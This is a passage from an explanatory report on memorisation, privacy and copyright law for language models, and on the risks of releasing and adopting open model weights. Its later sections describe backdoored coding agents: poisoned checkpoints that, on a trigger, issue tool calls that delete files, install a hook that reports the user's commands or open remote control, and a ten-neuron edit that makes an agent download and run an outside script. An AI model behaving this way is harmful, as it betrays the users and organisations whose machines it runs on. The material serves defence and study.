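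In another test with invented facts, a small model trained at ε = 13 or below learned none of them, even when every fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. That threshold shouldn't be applied to large training runs, because the test used a tiny dataset, where noise harms learning most, and VaultGemma learned many facts at ε = 2.

VaultGemma's developers compensated for the noise by training with batches of about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, on 2,048 of Google's AI chips. They planned the run using *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which models the trade-off between computing, privacy and performance. For a fixed computing budget, private training works best with a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training does.

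No larger open successor to VaultGemma seems to have appeared by October 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their privately pretrained model that September. Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining, but it protects only the fine-tuning data and leaves anything memorised in pretraining exposed. It also needs a strict ε if the starting model comes from an untrusted publisher, because tampered weights can bring an attacker's gain close to the limit that ε allows.

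### Hiding an output and removing a memory

An output filter compares a model's answer with an index of protected text and blocks the answer if a long enough run of tokens matches. The filter doesn't change the weights, so it offers no protection once someone has a copy of them. Like deduplication, it can also miss near-duplicates. VaultGemma completed 12.7% of Diwan and colleagues' passages to within 10% of the original, including 7.6% that it completed exactly. A filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would therefore have missed about 40% of these copies. Matching shorter runs would catch more copies but also block more legitimate quotations and common phrases.

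Filters can leak information too. If a filter blocks only text from the training data, an attacker can infer from a blocked answer that the text was in that data. The title of a 2023 paper by Ippolito and colleagues warns that blocking exact copies gives "a false sense of privacy".

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests for protected text. This stops many ordinary requests but leaves the text in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues still extracted such text with a jailbreak, and Liu and colleagues did so by fine-tuning on another author's novels.

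Unlearning tries to change the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The certain way to achieve this is to delete every copy and train again from the start, which is too expensive to do for each request. Cheaper methods adjust the finished model instead. A simple one minimises

error on data to keep − λ × error on data to forget

where λ sets how strongly the training pushes the model away from the unwanted text. The model can satisfy this by making the text unlikely after the prompts used in training, while the weights still hold enough information to produce it in another context. If λ is too large, the model may also lose related knowledge that it should keep.

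A failed extraction attempt is therefore poor evidence of unlearning. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) evaluates its method with Hayes and colleagues' measure, the probability of producing the exact text in one attempt. If unlearning cut that probability from 10% to 0.1%, an ordinary user would probably never see the text, but an attacker would have a 95% chance of getting it within 2,995 attempts, compared with 29 before.

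A convincing test of unlearning would also vary the prompts, fine-tune the model on unrelated text to see whether it reproduces the data again, and compare the result with a model that never saw the data. Auditing methods are still in development, and Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists a new framework for auditing unlearning, dated June 2026. Unlearning can also leak data, because someone with the model from before and after unlearning can compare the two to look for what changed.

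### Choosing between the defences

The defences differ in what they guarantee, whom they protect and what they cost.

| Defence | Guarantee | Whom it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | None | People and owners whose text recurs | Little computing; may remove useful repetition, such as attributions |
| Removing personal data | None | People whose details the software recognises | Wrong deletions and human review |
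| Differential privacy | A limit on what any attack can learn from one record | Anyone whose data fall within one protected unit | Much more computing, weaker performance and more false statements |
| Output filter | Blocks matches that fit its rule, on the developer's own service | Owners of text in the index | Upkeep of the index and blocked quotations |
| Refusal training | None | Owners of text that users ask for openly | Refusals of some legitimate requests |
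| Unlearning by adjustment | Usually none | People who ask for deletion | Further training and possible loss of related knowledge |
| Retraining without the data | Removes the data's influence if no copies remain | People who ask for deletion | A complete new training run |

Kandpal and colleagues point out that deduplication is worth doing even with differential privacy, because the influence of repeated records adds up. If a four-digit code appears in five records, the guarantee from training at ε = 2 puts no limit on an attacker's chance of guessing it. Deleting four of the copies before training lowers the maximum chance to 0.074%, with almost no downside.

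## What do these attacks mean for privacy and copyright law?

Deleting a record from the training files does not remove any memorised copy from the finished model's weights. The legal status of that copy depends, under both privacy and copyright law, on whether a model contains the data that people can recover from it. If it does, privacy law may apply to the weights themselves, and a company that distributes a model may also be distributing copies of songs or books. If it doesn't, the law applies only to training and to the model's outputs.

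### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national authorities apply the regulation consistently, whether models trained on personal data are always anonymous. The board answered no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), reasoning that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data and still hold the original information in mathematical form.

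A model therefore counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person whose data it was trained on:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtains the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The board says this likelihood must be "insignificant". Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time required, the available technology and any other information an attacker might hold.

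The number of people with access also matters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing someone's phone number each time a user asks a suitable question. The chance that the phone number appears at least once is about 1% if a company's employees ask 100 times, and about 95% if the public asks 30,000 times. The EDPB therefore says that authorities might reach different conclusions about an internal model and a public one.

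The test applies to every person, so a low average extraction rate can't satisfy it. Differential privacy, which the board recommends considering, comes closer to satisfying it, but a guarantee for each sequence, like VaultGemma's, could be too weak to protect someone whose details appear in many sequences.

The European Data Protection Board says that passing tests against known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. ChatGPT, for example, appeared safe until Nasr and colleagues found an unusual input that extracted training data. The developer also has to document its protections. If the documents don't show that the protections were effective, an authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting any data from the model.

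### The case that models store no personal data

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, concluded that language models store no personal data. This was nearly the opposite of the position the EDPB took in its opinion five months later. Bloomberg Tax called the Hamburg conclusion controversial in *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024).

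A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record only how such tokens relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they can point to a particular person. The HmbBfDI's main argument is that neither the tokens nor their relationships do this.

This argument would also imply that a text file doesn't store the names written in it, because the individual characters mean nothing separately. The information is in their order, and *The Secret Sharer* showed that weights can hold the order of nine random digits. The authority also points out that nobody can fully reconstruct a training dataset from a model, but a person whose address leaks is harmed even if the rest of the dataset stays hidden.

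The HmbBfDI's second argument rests on EU case law, under which a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. It thinks extraction attacks may fail on both grounds. It dismisses the $200 cost of the attack on ChatGPT because that figure leaves out the researchers' expertise and their comparison of the output with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair objection if the aim is to prove memorisation, but an attacker who wants a phone number doesn't need that proof and can check the number by calling it.

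The effort argument may still succeed for a well-protected model, since the EDPB's test also considers cost and time. But it can't support a rule for all language models, because the board requires a case-by-case assessment. Other German authorities were already less categorical. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Württemberg's authority said in October 2024 that people may be identifiable from numerically coded data. In 2025, the federal authority opened a *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models*, which started from the EDPB's opinion.

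### Access, erasure and unlawful training

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data, to correct errors and, in some cases, to have it erased. The HmbBfDI takes the view that someone about whom a chatbot makes false statements can use these rights only for the chatbot's input and output. If so, an output filter might be enough to comply with an erasure request.

If the weights also contain personal data, the same rights could apply to them and would be much harder to satisfy. A developer can't search weights for a name as it would search a database. To answer an access request, it could find passages about the person in the training data and test whether the model completes them, but the model may have memorised passages it fails to complete. The only reliable way to erase the data would be to retrain the model without it, which few developers could afford to do for each request.

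The two authorities also disagree about models trained on personal data without a legal basis. The HmbBfDI says that the violation doesn't affect the lawfulness of using the finished model. The EDPB says that this depends on whether the model still holds personal data:

- If it does and the developer also runs it, authorities decide case by case whether the violation affects its use.
- If it does and another company runs it, authorities should consider whether that company checked how the developer had trained it.
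- If the developer has made the model anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its use.

A developer that broke the law in training therefore has a strong reason to show that extraction fails. Authorities should take the utmost account of the board's opinion, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question for the whole EU. The Court had not ruled on it when the HmbBfDI wrote its paper.

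### GEMA v OpenAI

Courts have addressed this question sooner in copyright law than in privacy law. On 11 November 2025, a regional court in Munich, LG München I, ruled on the lyrics of nine German songs in a case that GEMA, a music rights society, brought against OpenAI. The judgment is *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) ("unlawful reproduction through memorisation of works in and by an AI language model").

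Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the lyrics of each song by title, then for particular verses or the chorus, without web search. The answers differed in places from the original lyrics, but the court found the lyrics clearly recognisable and too long and complex to match by chance. It cited the GPT-2 extraction study and Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay as evidence that models can memorise training data.

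OpenAI argued that users can provoke a model into producing almost anything. It demonstrated this with a riddle of 13 small tasks whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The court agreed that such a prompt dictates the output, but found that GEMA's questions did not. That distinction is sound, because a song's title doesn't supply its lyrics. GEMA could have strengthened the evidence by also asking for lyrics to songs released after the models were trained.

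The court then had to decide whether memorised lyrics are a reproduction. In German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, directly or with technical help. The court reasoned that:

1. The lyrics are fixed in the parameters, because the model can produce them recognisably.
2. It doesn't matter that the parameters hold only probabilities, just as an MP3 file is a copy of a song although compression discards part of the sound.
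3. Nobody has to identify which parameters hold which song. The court compared this to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file.
4. A chatbot and a screen make the lyrics perceptible.

The court added that a work can still be a reproduction if it is hard to retrieve, even if retrieval requires special knowledge such as full access to the parameters. It didn't need this point to decide the case, since simple questions had been enough to retrieve the text.

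OpenAI also relied on an exception in EU law that allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to assemble a training set, but held that it does not cover copies that remain in the model, because they serve no further analysis. OpenAI had described the repetition of training data as a rare bug. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a Danish government expert group has raised similar doubts about the exception.

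By this reasoning, a developer can't know whether the exception covers a training run until it has tested the finished model. Deduplicating the training data therefore also reduces legal risk, though it can't remove it.

The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models or outputs, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and held it liable for damages. OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), the company says the court misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and store no copies that anyone can simply retrieve. The online case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the appeal as pending in Munich's higher regional court in early September 2026. The first court did not refer the case to the Court of Justice, although both sides had suggested it. According to the European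 Audiovisual Observatory, the first court pointed to C-250/25, a Hungarian case then pending at the Court of Justice that was expected to clarify the same questions.

### Rulings on music, images and news

GEMA won a second case in Munich in July 2026, against the music generator Suno, which must pay damages (Rath, 2026, *Klage der Gema*). The case concerned the music of six songs, not their lyrics. The court found that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model contained the music of all six, and again held that the text-mining exception did not apply. To test the model, GEMA entered each song's full lyrics, style and title but specified no melody, harmony or rhythm, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*.

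The court called these prompts simple and open-ended. The Decoder disagrees, because a user who wanted a new song would be unlikely to enter all the lyrics of an existing one. This objection weakens the case for holding Suno responsible for the outputs more than it weakens the finding of memorisation. Lyrics influence a song's rhythm but don't determine its melody, so a close match must have come largely from the model. Testing lyrics from songs outside Suno's training data would show how much of the resemblance the words alone can produce.

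The Munich court also applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected the company's fair use defence. The court found that two American rulings that had allowed training on books, *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*, were different because the outputs in those cases had not given users substantial access to the training data. The judgment is not yet final.

The High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026). The Munich court relied heavily on computer science research and the London court on testimony from technical experts, according to *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). The underlying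 facts may also differ, because a language model can memorise a famous song that appears on many websites, while an image model retains nothing recoverable of most individual photographs.

In India, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court ruled in 2026 on a claim by the news agency ANI against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) describes the ruling as the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model infringes copyright, and calls the result a narrow escape for OpenAI. The paper's title suggests that the case depended on the difference between memorised text and text that a chatbot looks up. That difference matters for evidence in any country, because a chatbot can quote an article it found online even if the article isn't stored in the model's weights. This is why it was important that GEMA's lawyers excluded web searches.

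### Does it matter how hard extraction is?

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorised. Some have rejected the broader claim that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything it was trained on. Cooper and Lemley, a law professor who has represented AI companies in several of these cases, expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward. They consider this the most likely outcome under current law but unsatisfying as policy.

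One difficulty is that whether a model counts as a copy of a book could depend on the product's safeguards rather than the weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced most of the first *Harry Potter* book without a jailbreak, so its case seems straightforward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced even more of the book but needed a jailbreak. If refusals made extraction hard enough, a company could lawfully keep a nearly complete book in its model's weights, but the weights would count as a copy again once someone published a reliable jailbreak.

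The opposing view is that how a memorised work is retrieved doesn't matter. LG München I took this position, and Cooper and Grimmelmann likewise place the work in the model itself, not just in its outputs. The answer then doesn't depend on a company's filters, but if judges decide that a model contains a copy, plaintiffs could seek the model's destruction and a company might have to retrain from scratch, according to Stanford Law School's *AI’s Memorization Crisis*. Lemley has said that he isn't sure whether a model contains a copy or only instructions for making one.

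ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a site that tracks AI lawsuits, proposes a stricter rule that would require plaintiffs to prove memorisation of a specific work by showing an infringing output. The rule is simple to apply, but it favours developers whose filters hide what the weights contain.

Each approach needs different experimental evidence:

| Approach | What someone has to show | Useful evidence |
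|---|---|---|
| EDPB | An insignificant chance of recovering any person's data | Attacks on the weights and the finished service, aimed at the most exposed people |
| HmbBfDI | Personal data in the input or output | Records of conversations |
| LG München I | A recognisable work that someone can recover from the model, however difficult this is | Long matches, with training records or comparisons with unseen works |
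| Lemley and Cooper | Straightforward extraction of a particular work | The prompts, attempts, jailbreaks and cost required |
| ChatGPT Is Eating the World | An infringing output | The output and the prompt that produced it |

These approaches can lead to different results for the same model and book. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was extractable within 100,000 attempts per passage. The larger figure could matter under the Munich court's reasoning. Under the functional approach, even the smaller figure may be too high, since few people would call extraction that takes up to 100,000 attempts straightforward.

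## What do these attacks mean for releasing and adopting model weights?

Publishing a model's weights also publishes any text the model has memorised, and people who use those weights may be installing a backdoor. The two risks need different checks because a model can have either problem without the other.

### What a publisher gives away

The operator of a hosted model can respond to a leak by blocking the input that caused it, limiting queries, filtering answers or withdrawing the model. For example, OpenAI worked to block the input that drew training text out of ChatGPT after Nasr and colleagues reported it. These measures do not constrain someone who has downloaded the weights. That person can calculate the probability of any passage directly and test millions of candidates without anyone noticing.

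The publisher can delete the download page or issue corrected weights, but it can't fix or disable the copies people already have, and new attacks work on those copies. Liu and colleagues' 2026 attack, for example, recovered book text from Llama 3.1, which Meta had released in 2024.

A publisher needs to attack the weights directly before releasing them, including by fine-tuning them. The only defences for training data that still work after release are those applied before or during training, such as deduplication and differential privacy.

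In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through a hosted service or to selected testers, then publishes the weights if nothing serious turns up. This gives the developer more time to find problems, but it helps only with problems that someone looks for during the trial. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, and Carlini and colleagues published their extraction attack on it about a year after the last stage.

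### A poisoned coding agent

In November 2026, Microsoft published two warnings about backdoors in agents. One, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), covers poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its contributors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which measures the danger from checkpoints.

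The attacker in that paper fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a better coding model, and has no control over it afterwards. The victim runs it in a harness, the software that passes files and command results to the model and carries out the tool calls it returns. When a file or result contains the trigger, the model returns a harmful tool call, which the harness executes with the victim's privileges.

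Syros and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved, along with poisoned versions of some tasks. Each poisoned example had a matching clean one, which taught the model to continue normally when the trigger was absent. This training made the models worse at coding, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning on other tasks. The payloads deleted the working folder, installed a hook that reported the user's commands to the attacker, or opened the machine to remote control.

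To test the attack outside the training data, the researchers placed the trigger in five popular open-source projects. The attack succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials at a poison rate of 25%, and in 84% to 95% at 50%. The payload almost never appeared without the trigger. The stated poison rates compare the poison with the clean data alone. By the paper's formula for the full mixture, a rate of 50% means a quarter of all examples are poisoned. Someone slipping text into another developer's dataset could hardly reach that share, but a publisher controls all the data and can choose any share.

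The next table shows percentage scores on two tests of coding agents, with the success rate of the backdoor that installs the hook.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4 billion, poisoned | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
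| 9 billion, poisoned | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| 9 billion, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

The smaller model outperformed the original on one test, which would give people a reason to download it. The claim that reinforcement learning restores most or all of the lost ability is weaker for the larger model, whose overall scores barely recovered. Its scores look better if one excludes tasks that ran out of time, but a user would count those as failures.

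Even a perfect recovery would not show that a model is safe, because ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger. If a trigger appears by chance in one task in 100,000, a 500-task benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has about a 0.5% chance of including it. A company that runs a million tasks would encounter it about ten times.

A company can also miss a backdoor by testing in the wrong harness. Syros and colleagues trained one version of their backdoor to act only if a tool specific to Claude Code was available. With the tool, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger. Without it, or in another harness, the attack never succeeded. The ordinary version worked in other harnesses, though less reliably. In the 4-billion-parameter model, its success rate fell from 97.0% in Claude Code to 37.3% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, which formats commands differently.

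One weakness of the attack was that the poisoned examples included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger and the payload. When the researchers removed this reasoning, success on the open-source projects fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Someone who reads or automatically scans an agent's reasoning might therefore catch this version even if the agent's final answer mentions only the user's task, though an attacker would presumably try less obvious wording.

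### A backdoor in ten neurons

Microsoft's other warning, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes Lazarus, a backdoor that needs no training. An attacker who can edit the weights chooses a neuron that rarely activates and makes it respond to a trigger by forcing the model to output a chosen token. Several such neurons can together make the model output a command. Because these neurons rarely activate otherwise, the edits hardly affect ordinary performance.

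According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in the model Nemotron-Terminal-8B and asked it to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. An attacker needs write access to the weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so a company's own models are also exposed.

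Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's advice to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model, both before deployment and after each update. For each neuron *i*, the comparison measures

change(*i*) = ‖*w*ᵢ(checkpoint) − *w*ᵢ(base)‖

where *w*ᵢ is the neuron's list of weights. Legitimate fine-tuning makes changes throughout the model, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits, but Papailiopoulos says that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe.

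Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for these AI auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the auditors would catch an attacker who designs around them. *Kerkoporta* suggests that an attacker could do this by fine-tuning the backdoor into the model, since a search for large changes in a few neurons would probably miss it.

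### Backdoored weights and malicious files

A model download can also contain ordinary malicious code, which is a different problem from a backdoor. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run instructions when someone opens the file. Dark Reading's *Machine Learning Models* describes a 2022 demonstration in which researchers hid ransomware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. When the file was loaded, a short script inside it reassembled the ransomware and ran it. This was not a backdoor in the model, because the script ran the ransomware without the model having to process a prompt.

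SafeTensors, a format that stores weights without executable code, prevents this attack. But it does not prevent malicious behaviour that a model has learned, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out. A backdoored coding model would load safely from a SafeTensors file and issue its harmful command later.

A safe format doesn't protect against flaws in the loading software either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that crafted repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, could run code without the user's permission. The software ran its check and loaded the code at different points, so a repository could pass the check and then supply code the check had not covered. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in May 2026.

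Attackers have put malicious files on public sites. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites nullifAI, a case on Hugging Face that exploited the pickle file format. By contrast, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed an attack on real users through a backdoor in a language model's weights. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique, but its statement does not cover other techniques. People can download backdoored models, such as Gaperon, but researchers planted those backdoors for study.

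The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. Banerjee, in an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, since victims and attackers both have reasons to keep quiet. A harmful command from a backdoored agent could also look like a mistake or a prompt injection. The attack also takes little time or money to attempt. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open model reliably write code that attackers could exploit.

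### Signatures, records and permissions

To sign a model, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The downloader recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is the one that the key holder signed. A backdoored model can still have a valid signature, because signing doesn't involve testing how the model behaves.

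Attackers may also control the key or account. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes an attack in June 2026 in which intruders hijacked a software publisher's credentials and released malicious packages with signed records of origin. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that in November, attackers published two versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package that stole developers' credentials. Both cases involved software rather than weights, but model accounts have the same weakness.

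Signing is still worth doing because it gives defenders a trustworthy original for comparisons such as Microsoft's. Adoption of signing was limited in May 2026, and model-sharing platforms had no common standard for checking a model's integrity.

Dataset records list where training data came from and how the developer processed them. Others can use these records to look for lapsed domains, files that no longer match their hashes, or a source that later proves to be poisoned. But the records can't prove that they are complete or that the developer trained on exactly those files. Even a developer who keeps honest records could overlook 250 poisoned documents among billions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and data records improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely.

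Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the damage from an undetected backdoor. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolated sandboxes, restricting outbound traffic, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. Against the payloads in *Kerkoporta*, network restrictions could stop the hook from sending anything out and keep the attacker from taking remote control, and a sandbox would confine the deletion to a copy of the files. Human approval is less dependable, because the harmful call can arrive alongside a useful one and a busy reviewer may accept both.

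These limits can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its job, or from writing flawed code that a developer later installs. But they are useful even if the model is clean. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* recommends much the same measures against prompt injection.

### One company, from download to deployment

Suppose that a company downloads an open checkpoint, fine-tunes it on customer records and deploys it as an agent for its support staff.

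1. Before loading the model, the company checks the signature, chooses a format without executable code, updates its loading software and opens the file on an isolated machine. It now knows that it has the publisher's file and has reduced the risk of malicious code. It doesn't know how the model will behave.
2. It compares the weights with the declared base model, runs a trigger scanner, and tests the model in the harness its staff will use. A suspicious result is a reason to reject the checkpoint, but a clean result doesn't prove that there is no backdoor.
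3. Before fine-tuning, it removes duplicates and unnecessary personal details from the records. A tampered checkpoint might be designed to capture the rest, so the company trains with a strict differential privacy limit for each customer or starts from a publisher it has better reason to trust.
4. It tests the tuned model for memorised records, then deploys it with access only to the accounts and network addresses that the job requires. If it keeps the weights private, it can still filter answers or withdraw the model. If it publishes them, it takes on all the risks of a publisher, with its customers' records now among the possible training text.

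The publisher of a checkpoint knows its history, but the company that adopts it will hold the private records and bear the damage from an attack. The company's customers are the least able to check the model.

| Party | Can verify | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Its data sources and training process; whether known attacks extract training text; the file it signs | That no contributor planted a backdoor; that future attacks will fail |
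| Company | The signature and file format; changes from an available base model; its own records, tests and permissions | The original training data; the absence of a hidden trigger |
| User | The answers they receive, and any action the agent asks them to approve | Which model is running; what it trained on; where their data go |

A company can learn more about a model by asking its publisher for signed base weights, a dataset record and the results of extraction tests. It can pass some of this information on to users, who otherwise have little to judge the product by.

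### Does openness make models safer?

Outsiders can scan open weights for backdoors, compare versions and repeat each other's experiments, which they can't do with a closed model. For example, Microsoft's trigger scanner needs the model files, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Most research on defences exists because people could download and alter models.

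Publishing the training data allows more checks. Graf and colleagues could estimate how many poisoned comments would reach Dolma 3 because its sources and filters are public, and Cooper and colleagues could compare text that OLMo 2 had seen with text that it hadn't. This openness also helps attackers, who can study the filters before writing their poison and confirm which extracted passages are in the training data. If only the weights are published, people can still scan them for backdoors and make unlimited extraction attempts, but outsiders can only guess where the training data came from.

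Problems are easier to contain in closed services, because the operator can filter an answer, block an account or replace the model for everyone at once. But customers have to trust the operator to look for problems, report them and clean the training data well. Closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude have leaked training text too.

Memorised private data is a strong reason to keep weights closed, since one successful extraction from a public copy can't be undone. The case for openness is better when the concern is backdoors, but it depends on people actually checking the weights for them. A downloadable model that nobody has scanned gives its users no more assurance than a closed one, and an operator can't withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

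### European and American guidance

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter calls for proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training text. Its security chapter covers the most capable models, those that pose systemic risk, and calls for protecting unreleased weights from theft and checking training data for signs of tampering. The duty to secure a model's weights ends when the developer publishes them, which is reasonable for theft but leaves adopters unprotected if they later receive an altered copy.

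In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners issued advice on securing AI data. They recommend tracking where data came from, signing trusted versions and checking hashes to detect changes. They also discuss the lapsed-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. NIST's Generative AI Profile, from July 2024, suggests testing models against data poisoning and membership inference, and monitoring their output for personal information. Both documents are voluntary, so an adopter who wants a publisher to follow them has to write that into a contract.
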